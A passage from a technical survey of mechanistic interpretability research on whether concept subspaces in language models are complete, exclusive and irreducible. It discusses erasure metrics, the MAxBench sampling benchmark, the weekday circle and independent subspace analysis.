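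Eastwood and Williams score a code by training a regression to predict each concept from it and recording each entry's share of the prediction. Their compactness score for a concept is 1 minus the entropy of these shares, using the number of entries as the base of the logarithm. If the two copies of verb number contribute equally, the shares are 0, ½ and ½, the entropy is 0.63 and the score is 0.37. Their modularity score for an entry applies the same formula to its shares across concepts, with the number of concepts as the base. The mixed entry in the other code contributes equally to both concepts, so it scores 0.

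These scores depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the code (language, number) by 45 degrees, both entries contribute equally to both concepts, and modularity and compactness fall from 1 to 0, but a linear probe still recovers each concept exactly. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for linear mixtures in general. Language model features rarely line up with the axes, so researchers have to apply the criteria to subspaces instead of single entries. Modularity then becomes exclusivity, and compactness becomes a limit on dimension.

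Ridgeway and Mozer argue that a good representation should be modular but need not be compact. An object's orientation is a single angle, but representing it by its sine and cosine keeps 359 degrees close to 0. Eastwood and Williams trained several image models to represent pictures of a teapot with ten numbers, and even the model with the most compact code used three of them for the teapot's horizontal rotation. The weekday circle would also score lower on compactness because it needs a plane, but that plane could still be exclusive to weekdays.

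Exclusivity also offsets a bias towards large representations, which both completeness and easy readout favour. Eastwood and colleagues compared image representations of different sizes on a dataset with seven underlying properties. A representation with 10 numbers held nearly all the information about these properties (0.99 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and one with 500 numbers held all of it. Ease of extraction rose more, from 0.72 to 0.93, mainly because simple probes do better with more inputs.

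### Measuring a subspace and its complement

Guerner and colleagues turned these requirements into four measurements. They split each activation H into its projection onto the concept subspace, H∥, and its projection onto the perpendicular complement, H⊥. They measured the information each part contains about the concept C and the next word X, using the language model's own next-word probabilities instead of a trained probe.

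Correlations between concepts complicate this. Guerner and colleagues imagine a language model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30% of the time. Suppose one axis encodes the verb and a perpendicular axis encodes whether it is singular or plural. The verb axis alone then carries all 0.88 bits of information about number, because "go" is always singular and "walk" always plural. If the complement had to contain no information about number, the correct number axis would fail, and the only way to pass would be to remove the verb as well.

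They solve this by combining H∥ from one context's activation with H⊥ from another's, choosing the two contexts independently. Both "go" and "walk" are then paired with a singular number part 70% of the time and a plural one 30% of the time, so the verb axis no longer reveals the number. To estimate what H⊥ reveals, they hold it fixed, average the model's next-word probabilities over many sampled values of H∥, and compare the total probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

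Let I(C; H) be the information the activation carries about the concept, and I(X; H | C) the information it carries about the next word beyond the concept's value. A subscript q marks quantities computed from recombined activations. The four measurements, written as ratios, are:

- encapsulation = I_q(C; H∥) / I(C; H)
- erasure = 1 − I_q(C; H⊥) / I(C; H)
- containment = 1 − I_q(X; H∥ | C) / I(X; H | C)
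- stability = I_q(X; H⊥ | C) / I(X; H | C)

Encapsulation measures how completely the subspace holds the concept, and containment measures how well it excludes everything else. If the subspace is the whole space, H∥ is the entire activation and H⊥ is zero, so encapsulation and erasure are both 1, but containment and stability are both 0. If the subspace is only the origin, all four values are reversed.

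Guerner and colleagues tested verb number in English and grammatical gender in French. They left out words without a value for the concept, so each concept had two values, and the subspace they found for it with LEACE was a line.

| Measurement | Whole space | Number, GPT-2 Large | Number, Llama 2 7B | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Erasure | 1 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
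| Containment | 0 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The line for verb number held only about half of the information about number, and the other dimensions still revealed almost a quarter of it. So the line was not complete, and some of the concept remained outside it. For gender, the line held about a third. Guerner and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the French model, which is smaller and had less training data. (Stability can exceed 1 because its numerator comes from recombined activations and its denominator from real ones.)

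High containment and stability are weak evidence on their own, because a random line in a space with thousands of dimensions would hold very little information about the next word and so would probably score close to 1 on both. The verb-number line is different because it holds half of the information about number and little else. Even so, a containment of 0.78 in Llama 2 is low for a single dimension, which Guerner and colleagues take as a sign that features for number are highly correlated with other features.

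Results varied much more for opinions in restaurant reviews, where the line for a concept such as food quality or noise level held between 9% and 97% of the relevant information, depending on the concept and the model. Guerner and colleagues could not determine why LEACE left some concept information behind. Correlations may have skewed its results, since it uses real activations instead of recombined ones, or the model may encode part of the concept nonlinearly.

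A line that doesn't capture all of a concept can still be enough to control the output. Guerner and colleagues replaced the part of an activation that represents grammatical number with parts taken from contexts of the desired number. Both English models then usually gave the matching verb form the higher probability, almost as reliably as they had for the correct form before the replacement. The same procedure failed for French gender.

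### What a decoder can find outside the subspace

Whether any of a concept remains outside a subspace depends on the decoder. An unlimited decoder can usually still recover the concept from the complement, because removing a few dimensions rarely makes two different activations identical. The complement would contain no information about verb number only if the activations of singular and plural contexts had exactly the same distribution once the line for number was removed.

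An unlimited decoder makes completeness trivial to achieve but exclusivity nearly impossible. If a subspace holds the day of the week and nothing else, all texts about Monday must have exactly the same projection onto it, or the decoder could tell some of them apart. The subspace must therefore be perpendicular to every difference between two Monday activations. With enough varied texts, these differences span the whole activation space, so the only subspace perpendicular to all of them is the origin.

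With a linear decoder, removing the differences between the class means is always enough to empty the complement, as the discussion of LEACE showed. But a subspace chosen this way may not be complete. In the earlier example, the activation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept and n is independent noise. Removing the first coordinate leaves only n, which carries no information about s, but the removed coordinate, s + n, does not determine s exactly. Projecting onto the line along (1, −1) gives s exactly, but the part of the activation outside that line still depends on s.

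In this example, no line holds all of s while leaving no information about s outside the line. The whole plane does both, but it also holds n. Even with a linear decoder, it can therefore be impossible to meet all the requirements at once, although each is easy to meet separately.

Nonlinear probes with limited capacity lie between these extremes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* includes them in its tests because an activation protected against linear probes can still depend on the concept. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports that existing erasure methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear probes. Its own method protects against them by gradually removing nonlinear dependence, and it tracks how much useful information is lost. The loss was smaller for more capable models whose representations were better disentangled.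 *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer few guarantees of complete erasure. A claim that nothing about the concept remains outside a subspace should therefore specify which decoder was used to test it.

### Sampling from the recovered region

Appapogu and colleagues test completeness and exclusivity by generating text. Their benchmark, MAxBench, treats a concept such as animals as a region of activation space. If the region represents animals, inserting any point from it into the model should make the model write about an animal, and different points should produce text about a wide range of animals.

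The benchmark covers six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. The training data for each consists of sentences that end with an example, such as "Egypt", and the activation comes from just before that word. Appapogu and colleagues compared ten methods of finding the region:

- Two methods find a single direction. DiffMean-r1 subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, and ReFT-r1 trains a direction for both detection and steering.
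- Five find an affine subspace centred on the concept's average activation. They are principal component analysis, factor analysis, a linear probe, a probe trained to have low rank, and DiffMean applied to pairs of examples.
- One combines directions from a sparse autoencoder, and another (MFA) selects one cluster from a model that divides activation space into thousands of clusters, each with its own small subspace.
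- Spline fitting draws a curve through the averages of ordered values, such as the seven days.

For methods that find a subspace of adjustable size, they tried ranks 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. An affine subspace consists of the points Lq + b, where the columns of L are the basis, q is a list of coordinates and b is the offset. They drew q from a normal distribution, scaled so that the points had lengths typical of real activations. They then replaced the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αs, where s is the sampled point and α sets the strength of the intervention. Each test used 30 points on each of five everyday instructions unrelated to the concept.

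Another language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how fluent it was and how well it followed the instruction. Diversity, also scored from 0 to 2, measured how evenly the outputs covered different examples and categories, such as mammals and birds. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of these four scores, so one very low score pulls it down. Appapogu and colleagues treat the concept rating as a measure of exclusivity and diversity as a measure of completeness.

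The table gives average scores across concepts for Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3, using each method's best rank. The isotropic baseline samples in all directions around the concept's average activation, and the prompting baseline asks the model to write about the concept.

| Method | Gemma (1B) | Gemma (27B) | Llama (8B) | Qwen (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
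| DiffMean-r1 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| MFA | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
| Five affine methods | 1.54–1.59 | 1.35–1.45 | 1.17–1.23 | 1.22–1.26 |
| Isotropic baseline | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The affine subspaces beat the single directions on all four models, but extra dimensions do not seem to be the main reason. The affine methods' scores changed little with rank, and even a line through the concept's average did nearly as well as a 16-dimensional subspace. The single directions also lacked an offset, and when Appapogu and colleagues removed the offset from the affine methods, their scores fell on every model. The sparse autoencoder's subspaces, which had several dimensions but no offset, scored about the same as DiffMean-r1 on Gemma 3 1B.

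The offset matters here because of the sampling. Every affine subspace fits inside a linear subspace with at most one more dimension, just as a line that misses the origin lies in a plane through the origin. But samples centred on the origin would seldom land near the concept's average. The result therefore shows more about where in activation space the model writes about animals than about which subspace holds the information.

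The isotropic baseline in effect tests the whole activation space, using samples centred on the concept's average. On Gemma 3 1B, its diversity was 1.53, about the same as for the affine subspaces (1.49 to 1.55), but its concept rating was only 1.12, compared with 1.50 to 1.64 for the subspaces. As one would expect, the whole space did as well as the subspaces on completeness but worse on exclusivity. Its overall score was still fairly close to theirs, which Appapogu and colleagues see as possible support for the view that concepts are typical points, or prototypes, rather than directions.

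On the other three models, the isotropic baseline scored far below the affine methods, so the concept's average was not enough and the basis mattered much more. Part of the gap came from broken text. The baseline's fluency was 0.64 on Llama and 0.27 on Qwen, compared with at least 1.56 for the affine methods.

Appapogu and colleagues also found evidence for completeness by holding out either whole categories or individual examples when fitting each region. On Gemma 3 1B, samples from the factor analysis subspace produced 72 instances of animals outside the training examples, while ReFT-r1 produced 6.

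A control with unrelated nouns gave mixed results. These nouns should not share a small subspace, so their scores should start low and rise with rank. This happened on Gemma 3 1B and Llama, but some real concepts scored lower than the unrelated nouns on Gemma 3 27B and, with some methods, on Qwen. Either these concepts have a shape that the methods cannot describe, or the methods could describe their shape but failed to find it.

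A subspace may also include more than the concept. The spline through the seven days includes the curve but not the space inside it. On Gemma 3 27B, the spline scored 1.93 for days, above prompting (1.87) and the affine methods (1.76 to 1.84). On Llama, it scored 1.71, below the affine methods (1.75 to 1.81).

MAxBench tests a weaker kind of exclusivity than Guerner and colleagues do. An output gets full marks for the concept if it mentions an animal, even if the sampled point also made the text more formal or changed its subject. The offset probably also carries some unrelated information, because it averages activations that all come just before a noun at the end of a sentence. A high concept rating therefore shows that points in the region express the concept, but not that the region holds nothing else.

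### When concepts share information

Strict exclusivity is impossible for many concepts because they share information. A subspace that reveals the day of the week also reveals whether it is the weekend. One could instead count only information beyond the concept against the subspace. Containment does this with I(X; H∥ | C), which measures what the subspace reveals about the next word once the concept's value is known. If the day is known to be Saturday, the fact that it is the weekend adds no information, so it does not count against the subspace.

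Concepts can also be correlated without one determining the other, as with the verbs "go" and "walk". Recombining activations removes such correlations from the measurement, but it produces combinations that may never occur in real text. Guerner and colleagues accept this because they need independence only to define a measure on which the correct subspace scores best. The approach is less convincing when concepts are linked by meaning. If Saturday and the weekend had separate subspaces, recombination would pair Saturday with "not the weekend", and it is unclear what output the model should then produce.

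A concept can remain in the complement even without correlations. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) points out that a model may infer a removed concept from the information that remains, so it also trains a separate probe within each class of the model's task. Suppose the remaining activation is +1 when the concept and the task label agree and −1 when they differ, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe for the concept trained on the whole dataset then does no better than chance, but one trained within either class is always right. The paper's experiments confirm that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within classes.

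Another response is to test several concepts together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Isolation to Entanglement* with sentiment, subject area, grammatical voice and tense. Most of the features they found with methods such as sparse autoencoders and probes responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Yet steering one feature often changed several concepts, even in idealised settings, so a feature that responds to only one concept may still affect others.

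Both requirements also depend on what counts as a concept. If the concept is the identity of the entire prompt, the whole activation space is complete and exclusive, because everything it holds is about the prompt. A less extreme example is the combination of day and language, which has 14 values for seven days and two languages. A subspace that holds both and nothing else meets both requirements for this concept, even if the network stores the day and the language separately.

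## Features that cannot be split into smaller ones

Engels and colleagues require each feature to be irreducible, to exclude combinations such as day and language. Their test depends only on how a feature's values are distributed over the inputs, not on what the feature means, so a researcher can run it without choosing a concept first.

### Two ways to split a feature

Engels and colleagues rotate a feature f that has several coordinates with a matrix R, shift it by a vector c and cut the result, Rf + c, into two shorter lists of numbers, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and cut makes it either separable or a mixture. It is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). It is a mixture if b is exactly zero for some share of the inputs but not for the rest. The probabilities cover only inputs on which the feature is active.

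A circle is irreducible. Suppose the values are spread evenly and continuously around a circle of radius 1. Rotation doesn't change this distribution, so checking one pair of axes is enough. The vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1, but it is 1 or −1 when the horizontal one is 0, so the coordinates are dependent. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it in at most two points, which have probability zero.

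A Gaussian cloud, by contrast, is separable. Its contours are ellipses, and rotating the axes to line up with them makes the coordinates uncorrelated, which for a Gaussian means they are independent. This works in any number of dimensions, so a Gaussian feature can always be split into one-dimensional features.

A dog-breed feature is a mixture if each breed has its own axis, for example (1, 0, 0) for beagles, (0, 1, 0) for poodles and (0, 0, 1) for huskies. If a is the first coordinate and b is the other two, then b is zero for every beagle. Poodles and huskies can be split in the same way.

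Every place has both a latitude and a longitude, so the two are not a mixture. But if they are independent, they are separable, and Engels and colleagues would not regard them as one feature. The latitudes and longitudes of real places are only approximately independent. For example, a city near 140° east is more likely than most to lie near 36° north, because Tokyo is there.

Taken literally, the mixture condition also splits the days of the week if they lie at seven exact points on a circle. Rotating and shifting the axes so that one runs through Monday and Tuesday makes b zero for both days. Real activations scatter around such points, so they never meet the condition exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced both conditions with scores.

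### Measuring how nearly a feature splits

The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

Mutual information measures how many bits of information one part gives about the other, so a low index means the feature can almost be split. A rotation of a feature with two coordinates is a single angle, and Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. At each angle, they sort the points into a 40-by-40 grid and sum p(a, b)·log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))] over the cells. The exact index is zero for a Gaussian cloud and 1.95 bits for seven equally likely points spaced evenly around a circle.

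The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits into a thin strip:

M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε·√E[(v·f + c)²]).

The direction v and the number c set the position of the strip, and ε sets its width relative to the typical size of v·f + c. Engels and colleagues use ε = 0.1. They find the best strip by gradient descent, starting with a blurred boundary and sharpening it over 10,000 steps. A high index means the feature is close to a mixture.

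Features with the same number of values can have very different indices. If seven equally common dog breeds each have their own axis, a strip around zero on the beagle axis contains the other six breeds, so the index is 6/7, or 86%. For seven points around a circle, the index is 2/7, or 29%, because no strip this thin contains more than two of them. For a continuous circle, the index is about 22%.

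### The search in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues took about 25,000 sparse autoencoder directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and grouped them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. They projected the activations reconstructed from each cluster onto four planes, spanned by principal components 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. The first component often reflects how strongly the feature is active, so the circles usually appear in components 2 and 3. They averaged the indices S and M over the four planes and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M).

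The weekday, month and year circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. In a random ranking, three given clusters would all land in the top 28 about once in 50,000 times. But Engels and colleagues had already picked these clusters by eye from plots of about 500, and both scores favour circles. The ranking therefore shows that the scores detect circles, but gives much less reason to believe that the other high-ranking clusters are single features. The ranking also depends on the formula. When each cluster was ranked by its better position on the two separate indices, the three circles came 8th, 105th and 12th.

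The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B and found the days and months again, but no other clearly irreducible feature that they could interpret. They could not explain why they found so few. They may have failed to recognise some, their clustering may have been too weak, most such features may have more than two dimensions, or there may not be many.

### A sphere has no smaller parts

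Irreducibility stops a researcher from padding a feature with unrelated dimensions. If the language of a text is independent of the weekday it mentions, adding a coordinate for language to the weekday circle produces a separable feature. However, the criterion allows padding with anything that depends on the weekday, such as a coordinate for how much a text discusses leisure. Whether a feature can be split also depends on the texts. If every French text in a collection came from a Sunday newspaper, language and weekday would be dependent, and the combined feature might no longer split, even though the network had not changed.

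The criterion also sets no upper limit on dimension. If a feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in k dimensions, then however we rotate the axes and split the coordinates into a and b, |a|² + |b|² = 1, so a determines the length of b. This length varies from input to input, so a and b are dependent, and shifting them does not change that. The distribution is not a mixture either, because fixing b at one value leaves a slice of the sphere, like a circle of latitude on a globe, which has probability zero. A uniform distribution on a sphere is therefore irreducible in every dimension from 2 up to d.

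If a network's activations were spread evenly over a sphere in activation space, the whole space would count as one irreducible feature, and the trivial solution to the decomposition formula would pass the test.

The whole activation space normally fails the test of irreducibility if activations are sparse sums of features, as the decomposition reading claims. If the features active on any input together have fewer than d dimensions, where d is the dimension of the activation space, then each activation lies in a lower-dimensional subspace spanned by its active features. There are finitely many combinations of features, so at least one has positive probability, which makes the activation a mixture and therefore reducible. Irreducibility thus excludes the whole space if the hypothesis is true, but may admit it if the hypothesis is false. Only the further claims that features are many and low-dimensional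 exclude it in both cases.

In practice, the scores have the opposite weakness. Engels and colleagues computed them on planes, and a high-dimensional sphere looks almost like a Gaussian cloud when projected onto a plane. The exact mutual information between two coordinates of a uniform sphere falls quickly:

| Dimensions of the space (k) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.79 |
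| 4 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.01 |

In tests on synthetic data, Engels and colleagues took values below 0.5 bits as a sign that a feature was probably separable. By that standard, a sphere in four dimensions would look reducible although it is not. Their search could therefore have missed irreducible features with more than three dimensions, which fits one of their explanations for finding so few.

They acknowledge two other limits. Their definition is purely statistical, so it does not test whether the network uses the parts together. The scores give only a degree of reducibility, which they call "possibly subjective", since the definition sets no minimum value for an index.

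### Splitting by what the network computes

In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe an alternative based on computation. It starts from a representation space, where swaps between prompts always succeed. Let M be the part of the network after the layer in question, and let h read the answer from its output, for example by picking the weekday with the highest score. A representation space with projection P is reducible if P is the sum of projections P₁ and P₂ onto two perpendicular representation spaces, and

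h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x))

for every activation x in the set. In other words, running the rest of the network on each part separately and adding the outputs gives the same answer as running it on both parts at once. The network then has no need to combine them. The weekday circle should fail this condition if the network needs both coordinates, since the horizontal one alone does not separate Tuesday from Sunday.

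Engels and colleagues did not use this as their main definition because it requires a chosen set of prompts, while the statistical definition allows a search without one.

Read literally, the alternative does not exclude the whole space if at least two prompts have different answers. If the whole space split into two perpendicular representation spaces, we could combine one such prompt's activation in the first space with the other's activation in the second. The model would then have to give both prompts' answers, because each space is a representation space. It cannot give both, so the whole space is irreducible, and only the separate requirement of minimal rank rules it out.

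### When the decomposition is unique

Signal processing researchers had met the same problem two decades earlier. Independent component analysis takes several mixed signals, such as recordings of people talking over one another, and looks for a linear map that recovers the independent sources. Independent subspace analysis allows a source to have several dimensions. *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) reports that earlier procedures assumed the number of dimensions of each source was known.

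Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, dropped that assumption. He observed that without some restriction "no decomposition would be enforced at all", because the entire signal could count as one source. He therefore allowed only irreducible sources, which contain no independent source of lower dimension. He noted that the result can still be trivial if the whole signal is irreducible, as the sphere is.

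Theis proved that any random vector with a finite covariance splits into independent irreducible sources. If none of them is Gaussian, the split is unique except for the order of the sources and the choice of coordinates within each one. Two Gaussian sources with equal variance remain independent after any rotation, so the split between them is not unique. When Gaussian sources are present, the theorem identifies the Gaussian part only as a whole. A later paper states the irreducibility condition in its title, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*.

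For network activations, such a theorem would mean that the subspaces depend on the distribution and not on the algorithm that finds them. But Theis's definition allows any invertible matrix, while the definition of Engels and colleagues allows only rotations. In the earlier example with cat vector (1, 0) and happy vector (1, 1), the activation is (cat + happy, happy). Suppose the two values are independent, never zero and not Gaussian. An invertible matrix recovers them, so Theis's definition splits the plane into two lines, and his uniqueness theorem rules out any other pair. But the probes that recover the values, (1, −1) and (0, 1), are not perpendicular, so no rotation can recover both. Under the definition of Engels and colleagues, these two unrelated features therefore form one irreducible feature. If either value were sometimes zero, the activation would lie on a line in those cases,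 and the mixture condition would classify the combined feature as reducible.

Theis, by contrast, sets no mixture condition. The seven dog breeds would stay together as one source because the presence of one breed excludes the others, which makes their coordinates dependent.

Superposition is a bigger obstacle, because an invertible d × d matrix can separate at most d sources and the hypothesis supposes that networks store many more than d features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved a uniqueness theorem that covers this case for one-dimensional features. The theorem assumes that each activation is an exact sum of at most K features, that the directions are far enough from being linearly dependent that the activation determines the values, and that every combination of K features occurs, with sufficiently varied values. Under these assumptions,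 no other dictionary can describe all the activations using fewer than K features at a time, and any dictionary with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least 2K at a time.

Peng and colleagues also found evidence of such stable directions in two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in sparse autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had a match in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 directions. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

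This is evidence for one-dimensional features in general, but the theorem does not settle whether the weekday circle is one feature or several. The theorem applies only when every combination of features occurs, whereas the coordinates of a circle always occur together. Peng and colleagues point out that two features active on exactly the same inputs cannot be disentangled.

### How recent methods choose the dimension

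Engels and colleagues first found single directions and then grouped them. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz proved in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that a similar two-step procedure is valid for some kinds of source, including elliptically symmetric ones such as circles and spheres. The hard part is deciding which directions belong together. Theis's algorithm used a threshold, and in one test with sources of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 dimensions, it wrongly split a two-dimensional source into two one-dimensional ones.

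Huang and Hahn (2025) also use a threshold in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They rotate the activation space and cut it into small subspaces of equal size. They then adjust the rotation so that each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour within each subspace, which tends to make the subspaces less dependent on one another. From time to time they estimate the mutual information between pairs of subspaces, divide it by the pair's total dimension, and merge the pairs with the highest values above the threshold. They stop training when no pair exceeds the threshold.

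To test the result in GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn changed one piece of information in the input, such as the previous word, and swapped one subspace at a time. They scored how strongly the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces, from 0 for evenly spread to 1 for a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse autoencoder directions and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, their subspaces started with at least 32 dimensions and could only grow, so the method could not have isolated a two-dimensional weekday circle. They suspect that many variables with few values, such as sentiment, occupy much smaller subspaces.

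They equate their groups of features with the irreducible features of Engels and colleagues, but their groups meet only half of that definition. The features in one of their groups are mutually exclusive, like dog breeds. Such a group is a single source in Theis's sense, but it can be a mixture, which would make it reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) build subspaces into the autoencoder by replacing single directions with groups of directions that switch on and off together. For GPT-2 Small, they used 4,096 groups of six directions each, with 20 groups active at a time. They penalized the sum of each group's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) to encourage groups to use fewer dimensions than they have.

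On synthetic data with known features, the penalty lowered the effective rank of groups that matched one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, well above 1. Groups that matched eight-dimensional features kept a rank of 7.9. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that, for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the best solution uses one group if the group is wide enough and the penalty small enough. Their proof works for a sphere of any dimension, so here too the researcher has to supply the upper limit on dimension.

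The groups hold more information about related values than single directions do. A linear classifier using one group identified which member of a family a text mentioned, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy. A classifier using up to six directions from the best ordinary autoencoder reached 68.9%. But one six-dimensional group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in a separate region. A token that names a day does not also name a month, so this group may well be a mixture of several features.

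A larger block always makes the activations easier to reconstruct, so reconstruction alone would favour the whole space. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the block size by description length, the same kind of trade-off that Voita and Titov used for probes. It weighs the better reconstruction from each added dimension against the longer description that dimension requires. In the image model DINOv3, the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

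Features can also appear low-dimensional because of the method used to find them. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) examined layer 18 of the language model Qwen 3.5. When training rewarded sparsity, most of the autoencoder's units had very low rank, with a tail of higher-dimensional ones. Without that reward, most had full rank. The low-dimensional structure may still be real, but finding it depended on the sparsity reward as well as the activations.

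Agreement between training runs would be better evidence that the subspaces are real. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. Individual unstable directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned stayed largely the same. But that subspace had an effective rank of about 59% to 65% of d, and any two subspaces of that size must share many dimensions.

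### One feature or several

There are other ways besides irreducibility to decide when one-dimensional features that occur together should count as a single feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah appealed to continuity and also asked whether there is a privileged basis, a set of one-dimensional features that describes the whole particularly naturally.

A circle has no such basis. When Engels and colleagues trained a small sparse autoencoder with ten directions on points from a circle, the directions spread out around it, and only some were active for each point. Any rotation of them would have worked just as well. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gives a practical reason for treating such coordinates as a unit. Its method switches a whole block of coordinates on or off. If it could select them independently,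 the block would split into one-dimensional features again.

Evidence for continuity is more limited. In the GPT-2 and Mistral plots, the days form clusters at the corners of a heptagon, with almost nothing between them. To see whether Mistral 7B uses the gaps, Engels and colleagues gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations from layer 30 onto the weekday plane. The "very early" version of each day shifted towards the day before, and the "very late" version towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. In a separate plot of Mistral's features, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

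Either a continuous circle of time or a separate feature for each day could produce these positions. If "very late on Monday" activates a Monday direction strongly and a Tuesday direction weakly, the sum lies on the straight line between the two days, while a continuous circle would place it on the arc. Halfway between two neighbouring days, the line is 0.90 from the centre of a circle with radius 1. A plot of angles cannot distinguish the two explanations, and the distance from the centre is ambiguous because it also changes with how strongly the feature is active.

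## Addition and scaling inside the subspace

Distance from the centre of the weekday circle can measure strength only if moving outwards never changes the day. Chris Olah included this requirement in the definition of "linear" he proposed in Anthropic's July 2024 update. Under that definition, a representation is linear if its features combine by addition and their intensity is represented by scaling, however many dimensions each feature has.

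Composition as addition means that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of the vectors each would contribute alone. Intensity as scaling means that multiplying a feature's vector by a positive number changes how strongly the feature is present, but not its value. Suppose Tuesday contributes (0.62, 0.78, 0) and French contributes (0, 0, 1). A French text that mentions Tuesday then has the activation (0.62, 0.78, 1). If Tuesday is twice as prominent, the activation becomes (1.24, 1.56, 1). If the text mentions Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the activation is (−0.22, 0.97, 1).

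Each day therefore has its own ray from the origin. The angle gives the day and the length gives the strength. As the strength falls, the circle shrinks to a point. Olah allows a constant shift that moves the rays' common starting point away from zero. He also notes that features can be added safely if their subspaces are nearly orthogonal, although this is not strictly necessary.

A network that satisfies the second condition cannot encode temperature as distance from the origin, because 20 and 40 degrees would lie on the same ray, where points represent the same value at different strengths. It could put them on different rays, at (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4), but the points then span a plane. A feature such as anger needs only one ray, because its value is a strength.

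The formula of Engels and colleagues, V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …, includes addition but does not specify what happens to the meaning when f doubles. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) includes both addition and scaling in one formula, ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …, where each ρ is a strength and each v is a vector of length 1 in the feature's subspace.

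A single feature that fills the whole activation space also satisfies this formula, with ρ as the activation's length and v as its direction. The scaling condition can fail only if the researcher specifies the feature's value independently of the activations. The researcher can then lengthen the weekday component of an activation and check whether the model still treats the day as Tuesday.

### A possible third condition

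Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. This follows from the first two conditions for one-dimensional features with well-separated directions, but not for days of the week arranged on a circle. Neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart, so the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday at strength 1 and 0.62 for Wednesday at strength 1. Wednesday at strength 1.6 therefore gives about the same dot product as Tuesday at strength 1.

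A linear function cannot measure how strongly the text mentions a day of the week regardless of which day it is. The seven day vectors add up to zero, so a linear function that is positive for some days must be negative for others. The network could solve this by adding a coordinate in which all seven days have the same positive value. That coordinate would grow with the strength of the mention for every day. The clusters in GPT-2 may have this shape, since their first principal component often reflects strength.

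Olah did not know how best to define the third condition, or whether it belonged in the definition. The vectors for nearby points on a curve are nearly parallel, and he suspected that networks bend these curves through extra dimensions to keep the points apart. The apparent noise around a clean circle might then be essential. He was "not at all confident" that any of his definitions would last.

Adding one vector per concept doesn't capture how the concepts are related. If the activation for "the dog bites the man" were the sum of one vector each for dog, bite and man, "the man bites the dog" would have the same activation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that feature vectors are only a partial success until researchers understand how networks represent such relationships, if they do. A network could use one vector for the dog as biter and another for the dog as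 victim, but it would then need a separate vector for each role the dog can play.

### Storing order as magnitude

A network that has to remember a sequence faces the same problem, because a plain sum of token vectors loses the tokens' order. Csordás, Manning and colleagues found in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) that small networks can solve it by scaling the token vector at each position to a different order of magnitude.

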